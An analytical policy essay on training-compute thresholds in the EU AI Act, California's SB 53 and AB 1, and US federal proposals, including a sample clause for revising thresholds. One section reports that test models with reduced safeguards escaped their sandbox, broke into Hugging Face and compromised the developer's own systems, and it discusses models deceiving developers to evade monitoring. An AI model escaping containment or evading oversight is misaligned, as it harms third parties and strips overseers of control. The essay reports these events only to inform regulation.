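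A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it only if the change is significant. The European Commission will normally assume that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies such a model on this scale becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission.

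The test is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on it. A single absolute compute threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

Few companies come near a third of the original model's training compute, since fine-tuning usually takes far less, and the Commission itself describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule's worst gap is that a company can remove a model's safety training with very little compute. The underlying test of a significant change in risk could still apply, but the modification would fall well below the one-third threshold. Several unconnected companies could also each add 30% of the original compute in turn without any of them becoming a provider.

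American law leaves a different gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 5 × 10^25. In Europe, the second company takes on the full duties because it has used more than a third as much compute as the original training. In California, the finished model is above 10^26, since the definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology counts later modifications. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model, so the law probably covers neither company.

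### Who can move the line

Each of these devices adjusts the treatment of particular models. The laws and proposals differ on who changes the threshold itself when it no longer fits.

| Kind of line | Who can move it | Direction | Evidence needed | Cost in predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number (New York, Illinois) | The legislature | Either | None | Low between votes, then a sudden change |
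| Number an authority may change (EU) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Either | Technical developments that make the line out of date | Moderate: a change needs no new law |
| Fixed number with yearly advice (California) | The legislature, after a report | Either | Statutory factors for the report, none for the vote | Low: the report gives early warning |
| Line relative to the best current models | The leading developers, by what they train | Usually up | Measurements of the current frontier | High, unless a regulator fixes each year's figure in advance |

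A fixed number is easiest to plan around, but it covers weaker or stronger models as algorithms change. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026) was meant to prevent this by requiring the Commission to keep its thresholds up to date by delegated act. Parliament and the member states have three months to object to a change, and can extend that period by another three.

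The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a smaller training run can then produce the same abilities, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models over the line. The Commission's 2024 explanation says the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models, which favours raising it. Someone who wants the law to keep covering a particular dangerous ability would read the same evidence as a reason to lower it.

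Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's research arm then published six studies, which covered the compute threshold and the use of a model's reach as a sign of risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

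Even so, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, though observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. The July text kept it at 10^25. Developers therefore had a stable number but no assurance that it would last, because an authority that can revise a threshold but has no deadline for doing so can leave the question open indefinitely.

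California sets deadlines for review but gives the reviewer, its Department of Technology, no power to change the threshold. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report from the department for every year from 2027 to 2039, with no end date. Anyone could submit comments through an online form until June 2026, and the department may publish them under the sender's name. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence, and it gives developers notice of a change months before any vote.

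The legislature does not have to wait for the report, respond to it or explain departing from it. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with a threshold of 10^25, more than three weeks before the first report was due. The advice can still matter, because a legislator who proposes a different number from the department's will be asked why.

A line defined relative to the best models would not need these procedures. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The proposal cites Europe's comparison of models with the most advanced ones as a precedent.

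A purely relative line makes one company's duties depend on another's training runs. Suppose the law covers any model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the largest is 5 × 10^26. A developer that starts a run of 6 × 10^25 expects to be covered. If a rival finishes a run of 10^27 first, the line rises to 10^26 and the developer is no longer covered. An agency could prevent such surprises by setting the line each January from the previous year's runs, so that developers know it before they start. It would still have to keep any model with a known dangerous ability under the law, however far the frontier had moved.

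Legislators could also write a formula that lowers the threshold as algorithms improve. That would keep the law aimed at the same abilities, but people would then argue about the rate of improvement used in the formula. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 should drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it should drop to about 3.5 × 10^25. Researchers defend both rates, and a company just above the lower figure would have good reason to dispute the choice in court.

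### A revision clause that requires reasons

The following sample clause lets an agency move the threshold but requires it to justify each move. The figures are illustrative.

1. The line exists to bring under review any model that could give serious help with the harms listed in this act, while keeping the number of covered developers within what the agency can examine.
2. The agency shall review the line every year, and within 60 days of credible evidence that a model below it has such an ability.
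3. The agency may raise or lower the line only after publishing evidence that the existing number is now too high or too low for the purpose in paragraph 1. The same standard of evidence applies in both directions.
4. No single revision may change the number by more than a factor of four.
5. A new number applies only to training runs that begin at least six months after publication.
6. The agency shall decide separately which duties apply to developers that a revision newly covers.
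7. If the agency leaves the number unchanged, it shall publish its reasons.

Paragraph 1 prevents the confusion in the European text, where the same technical progress can support a change either way. Under paragraph 3, neither "the frontier has moved" nor "other governments use a lower number" is enough by itself to justify a change. Paragraph 4 lets an agency lower the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 but not straight to 10^25, so a legislature that wants the full tenfold cut has to vote for it. The last paragraph addresses the problem in Brussels, where doing nothing has required no explanation.

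Suppose the line is at 10^26 operations and a tester finds that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 gives novices serious help with a biological weapon. The agency can now show that the line is too high, so it lowers it to 3 × 10^25. It requires reports from the newly covered developers but leaves audits for later, because it has evidence about only one model. Suppose instead that an industry group asks the agency to raise the line to 3 × 10^26 because the number of covered developers has grown from 10 to 25. If the agency has the staff to examine 40, it refuses, because the growth is no reason to move the line.

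The six months' notice protects a developer that has already committed tens of millions of dollars to a run, but the threshold becomes outdated in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 during the notice period, and further before the next review. The agency should therefore choose a threshold suited to the months in which it will apply. It also needs a power like Europe's to designate a single dangerous model at once, so that it doesn't have to rush a general revision because of one model.

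## Worked case: lowering the American line from 10^26 to 10^25

Two American proposals would lower the line tenfold, to 10^25 operations. One is the federal bill that Anthropic has been circulating. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats models trained above 10^25 operations as frontier models, so it uses California's harm figures but not its compute figure. The other is AB 1, which California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026. Much of the pressure for new rules comes from an attack that OpenAI's models carried out in July.

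### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

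Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to the models' compute, the fact that they were still in testing, or the kind of harm they did, though the statute's wording suggests the harm.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and a person dies or is hurt.
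- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out that behaviour do not count.

No injuries from the attack have been publicly reported, and nobody has estimated the damage at Hugging Face at anywhere near the $1 billion in the law's test for a catastrophic risk. Only the clause on deception arguably applies. The models did get around OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking ability did not quite give them permission to escape. But the state would also have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

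The stage of development probably didn't decide the matter. According to the National Law Review, a developer has to publish its report on a model only at or before deployment. But the definition of an incident doesn't require deployment, and the California Department of Technology tells developers where to file summaries of the catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out compute as the explanation, because OpenAI does not usually publish how much it uses to train its models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under California law, so nothing it does can be a critical safety incident. Still, the type of harm is the most likely explanation, because it would have excluded the attack however much compute the models were trained with. In that case, a threshold of 10^25 would have changed nothing.

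The vetoed SB 1047 supports this reading. It also used 10^26, but its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That might well have covered the Hugging Face incident. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Reporting an incident to the state also may not inform the public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The public learned about this attack because OpenAI announced it.

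### What OpenAI, the state review and Carnegie want changed

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to request changes. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the break-in that had just happened at Hugging Face but would not cover the one inside OpenAI, although the company also asked for better protection against models that get around internal controls.

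In its later policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to impose security duties on developers, companies that host models, and organisations that build products with them. A training-compute line could not identify most of the hosts and product builders, since they may never have trained a model.

The state's own response began with an executive order in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated companies' security protocols. The order convened four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, to advise on a review by the Government Operations Agency. The Governor of California released the result on 18 November. It recommends that:

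- the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting a model down;
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

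The Governor's office did not list a new compute threshold among its recommendations. It says the baseline standards apply to "all AI companies", which, taken literally, would make a compute threshold unnecessary for those standards. A cap or a shutdown order is much more severe, and somebody will have to decide which developers it can apply to.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published its own report, *Trust but Verify*, eight days earlier, with writers from Carnegie, GovAI and other organisations. The report treats SB 53 as a first step and identifies three remaining needs for California: a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's policy for years. Several contributors have since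 moved to interested parties: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to the state emergency office that receives incident reports.

The case for repairing the incident rules is therefore strong and comes from several sources, including the company responsible for the attack. It is separate from the case for lowering the line to 10^25.

### How large the leading models are

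The best evidence for a lower number came in December, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, the American line misses most of the new models from one of the leading developers. McCandlish also cited a state review, probably the November one, but its listed recommendations neither support nor undermine a particular number.

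McCandlish did not give a total for any model or explain what the count included, and the counting method could change whether a model crosses the line. If a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, counting only pre-training puts the model below the 10^26 line. California's method includes the later training, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and puts the model above it. California and Europe also count distillation differently. If a small model is trained with 3 × 10^25 operations on the outputs of a much larger one, California counts only those operations, while Europe would add the compute used to generate the training data.

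David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, asked in an October post on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's bill could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb, giving the richest laboratories an advantage.

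The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, half of Sacks's figure. Leading developers may well have trained larger models without disclosing it.

McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. A company might train one model with 10^27 operations and then release eight smaller ones distilled from it, each below 10^26. Its leading model would match Sacks's description, and most of its releases would match McCandlish's. Under SB 53, the large model would make the company a frontier developer, but the company would not have to publish a report on the eight smaller models or report incidents involving only those models.

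Both figures describe size, so they don't show whether a model below 10^26 can do serious harm, which is what a legislator most needs to know before lowering the threshold.

Each man also has an interest in the outcome. Sacks invests in start-ups. Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than most of its smaller rivals, but McCandlish also admitted that the present law misses much of what Anthropic sells, and a lower line would cover those models.

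### What the lower line would be for

Lawmakers could have at least three purposes in moving the line, and each points to a different answer.

If the purpose is to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, the compute threshold matters less than the duties it triggers. The useful changes are a wider definition of an incident and rules for containing models during tests. This purpose is also a good reason to keep compute as the first measure, because a developer knows its planned compute before testing begins. OpenAI's models attacked while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so a law that required precautions only after a test result would have applied too late. A capability test would still be useful afterwards for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards or should stay inside the company.

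Another possible purpose is gathering evidence, which is how Carnegie explains SB 53. Regulators already hear about the largest models and know least about the ones just below the line, so a law meant to inform them should cover those models too. This favours 10^25 for reporting duties, but it doesn't show that the added models need audits.

The statute seems to have a narrower purpose, because it requires the Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Sacks takes the frontier to mean the largest training runs. If the largest run is 10^27, a line at a tenth of its size is 10^26. With Epoch AI's smaller figure for the largest run, the line would be 5 × 10^25. A line at 10^25 is between 1% and 2% of the largest run, so it is hard to defend as a measure of the frontier in that sense.

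Supporters of the lower line need "frontier" to refer to ability rather than compute. A distilled model can be close to the best in the world with a fraction of the compute, and McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic has released such models. But if ability is what matters, a test of ability would define the frontier most accurately. The practical version is a compute line with a clause covering any model that performs as well as those above the line. This could cover strong small models without covering every mediocre model between 10^25 and 10^26.

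### Working out the number

The usual argument for a cut is that training with 10^26 operations now produces a much more capable model than it used to. The threshold this argument supports depends on how fast algorithms improve and on which law the legislature wants to match. The table shows how much compute in December 2026 would give the same ability as 10^26 operations at an earlier date.

| Date whose abilities the law should keep covering | If the compute needed falls threefold a year | If efficiency doubles every 16 months |
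|---|---|---|
| October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |

A legislator who wants to restore the coverage of the 2023 order can reasonably propose 10^25, which lies between the two estimates. One who only wants to restore SB 53's original coverage should propose something like 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25, because 10^25 is too low for that purpose on either estimate. The California debate is about amending SB 53, so supporters of 10^25 should explain why their baseline is an order that President Trump revoked, or give another reason for the number.

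An upper bound on the models' training compute would help more than either calculation. OpenAI knows how much compute it used to train the two models that attacked Hugging Face. If one of them used 8 × 10^25, California would have direct evidence that a line at 10^26 can miss a model able to break into a real company. If both used 5 × 10^26, the attack would not support a lower line. California could ask for the figures without changing any threshold, and should do so before it votes.

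The costs of a lower line fall mainly on companies with small budgets. A $2 million audit would add 29% to the $7 million cost of a run at 10^25, compared with about 3% at 10^26. Sacks's objection is therefore valid against a law that requires audits solely because a run reaches 10^25.

A revenue test addresses most of the concern about audit costs. The same audit costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.4% of that revenue. In 2025 a California committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly. By September the figure had risen to $500 million, according to a later analysis (California Assembly, 2025).

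Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and earns $20 million a year. If California lowered its line to 10^25 and changed nothing else, the start-up would have to post a short report about each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, but it would face no fines if it didn't. The House draft would exempt it completely because its revenue is below $50 million, and neither approach would do much damage to Silicon Valley.

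Cheaper computing will bring more companies over the line, as Sacks predicts, but the revenue test will exempt them from the expensive duties until they are large. AB 1 would also strengthen enforcement, so its sponsors should specify which duties apply to a company of this size. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, thinks its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories.

Together, the figures support lowering the line for reports to somewhere between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, and using revenue to decide which developers must pay for audits. They do not support moving every duty to 10^25. To cover labs that rely on investors' money, a legislature would also have to count spending on AI research.

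### Whether 10^25 is more arbitrary than 10^26

A slightly different number would have worked as well as either 10^25 or 10^26, but this is harmless. If the line moved to 10^25, a developer at 1.01 × 10^25 would have the same complaint about a developer just below the line that one at 1.01 × 10^26 has now.

Sacks's stronger suggestion is that the line favours the company that proposed it. Anthropic wrote the federal bill, and fixed costs weigh more on its smaller rivals. But the number wasn't chosen to exempt Anthropic, since lowering the line would put more of its models under the law. If McCandlish is right, 10^26 spares most of those models. Each threshold therefore benefits a large company in some way, but neither looks rigged. A legislature could reduce suspicion by publishing how many developers would be covered at several candidate lines, including some that no company has proposed,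 such as 3 × 10^25.

Consistency with Europe is a weaker argument for 10^25 than it appears, because providers can contest the European presumption but not the American state definitions. Copying the European number into an American definition would therefore make the American rule stricter than Europe's, at least in who it covers. A bill that adopts 10^25 should also let providers contest whether they are covered.

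The Reason Foundation defends the current thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million as clear and narrow, but thinks the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

### How the options would fare in court

A legislature could write either compute line into a statute and expect to win an ordinary equal protection case. A judge could easily imagine a reason for 10^25, such as the spread of efficient models, and would not ask for proof. Sacks's objection about start-ups would be for the legislature to consider.

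The details of the threshold would matter in a free-speech challenge, because larger developers have to publish accounts of how they manage catastrophic risk. McCandlish's statement would help a company challenging the 10^26 line, since it suggests that the state requires a framework for a few models but leaves out most of a leading developer's other models. A 10^25 line would leave out fewer models, but it would also require more companies to publish these accounts, including some small ones.

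The revenue test answers the complaint about small companies but creates another problem. An AI company could compare the $500 million test to the exemption in Minnesota's newspaper ink tax, which left only 11 publishers paying. The state would reply that the test is based on ability to pay, not on what a company says. That is a good reply, but no court appears to have considered it for a frontier AI law.

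A capability test would face a different objection, that it is too vague. American courts can strike down a penalty if the law does not give people fair notice of what it covers, and "able to give serious help with a weapon" is much harder to interpret than a count of operations. A legislature could reduce this risk by having an agency publish the tests and passing scores in advance, which the agency would then have to defend with evidence. California has started to build a system that could help. The Governor's September order told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organisations that verify AI safety and one creating a registry of AI auditors.

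### Where a cut to 10^25 might lead

Anyone who argues that a line should keep covering the same abilities is committed to future cuts. Suppose a legislature adopts 10^25 in early 2027 for that reason. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the legislature would have to lower the line to 10^24 in about two years to be consistent. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, it would have to do so in nearly four and a half years. Sacks's word "eventually" fairly describes where this argument leads.

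Opponents of lowering the line can't conclude from this that 10^26 avoids the same problem, because any fixed line exempts more capable models every year. Choosing between the two lines means deciding how much coverage to give up to spare smaller developers.

A legislature can stop the sequence by giving a different reason for the cut. If it adopts 10^25 in order to collect evidence for three years, the next vote will depend on what the reports contain. If they show nothing worrying between 10^25 and 10^26, that is a reason to raise the line again.

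The duties are changing faster than the threshold. OpenAI asked for monitoring, the state review recommended shutdown orders and caps, and AB 1 proposes both heavier duties and a lower threshold. Voting on them together makes it hard to tell whether legislators think a model at 2 × 10^25 needs an outside evaluator or only a report. Separate votes would let a company support one change and oppose the other.

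OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked to extend it a few weeks after its own models escaped. The timing is some evidence that the company was responding more to the escape than to the precedent of an existing law, though that law did give it something specific to amend.

### Who should change the line, and when

For its January report on the definitions, the Department of Technology agreed to review only public comments received before 1 June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came about eight weeks later, followed by OpenAI's request, both expert reports and McCandlish's statement. The law requires the department to assess recent evidence, so it can consider these, but nobody has been able to comment on them through the department's form. The department should hold a second round of public comment before recommending 10^25 or defending 10^26.

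An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations. The Attorney General's department is now co-sponsoring AB 1, so with that power it might have made the same change by regulation. The current process is slower and leaves the decision with elected legislators, who can weigh the effect on start-ups against the risk.

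Under the sample revision clause, an agency could go no lower than 2.5 × 10^25 in one step. McCandlish's statement would not be enough evidence to start a revision, which would require totals for particular models and a test result for at least one of them. This would favour 10^26 for a few months and then probably a number between 10^25 and 10^26.

Congress may settle the matter first. California's department must follow a federal definition where it can, so Anthropic's bill would pull California towards 10^25 and the House draft towards 10^26. Companies that care about the California threshold therefore have good reason to argue about the federal one.

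### Facts and values in the dispute

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute the leading models use | Fact | A total for each model, counted by California's method |
| Whether compute alone would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face | Fact | OpenAI's totals for the two models |
| Whether models between 10^25 and 10^26 have dangerous abilities | Fact | Independent test results, matched with each model's compute |
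| How quickly the compute needed for an ability falls | Fact, but hard to measure | Repeated estimates by researchers using the same benchmarks |
| What the duties cost a start-up | Fact | Accounts from small developers after a year of reporting |
| Whether the law should keep up with the abilities of 2023, those of 2025 or the current frontier | Value | A vote on a stated purpose |
| How much cost to harmless developers is worth one dangerous model caught | Value | Public argument and a vote |
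| Whether an advantage for large companies is an acceptable price for earlier warning | Value | Public argument and a vote, though the size of the advantage is a fact |

Sacks's question about whether 10^25 is still the frontier is only partly factual. Even if developers published the training compute of every model, people would still disagree about whether a small model that performs like a large one belongs at the frontier, because they want the term to serve different purposes in the law.

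The reverse also happens. Someone who thinks start-ups deserve protection may describe their models as harmless, while someone who fears a catastrophe may describe the same models as dangerous. Testers could check both claims by measuring what the models can do. It would be useful to ask each side in advance what result would change its position. If testers found that a model at 3 × 10^25 could break into a well-defended company, would Sacks accept a lower line for such models? If they tested every model between 10^25 and 10^26 and found nothing dangerous, would Anthropic accept 10^26?

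Most of the missing facts belong to companies that have no duty to report them. A legislature could require every developer above 10^25 to file, once and in confidence, its training totals and the results of any tests for dangerous abilities. Filing would cost a small company very little, and the requirement would end without a second vote. Legislators could then decide about audits and permanent thresholds using numbers that McCandlish and Sacks have so far given only in outline.
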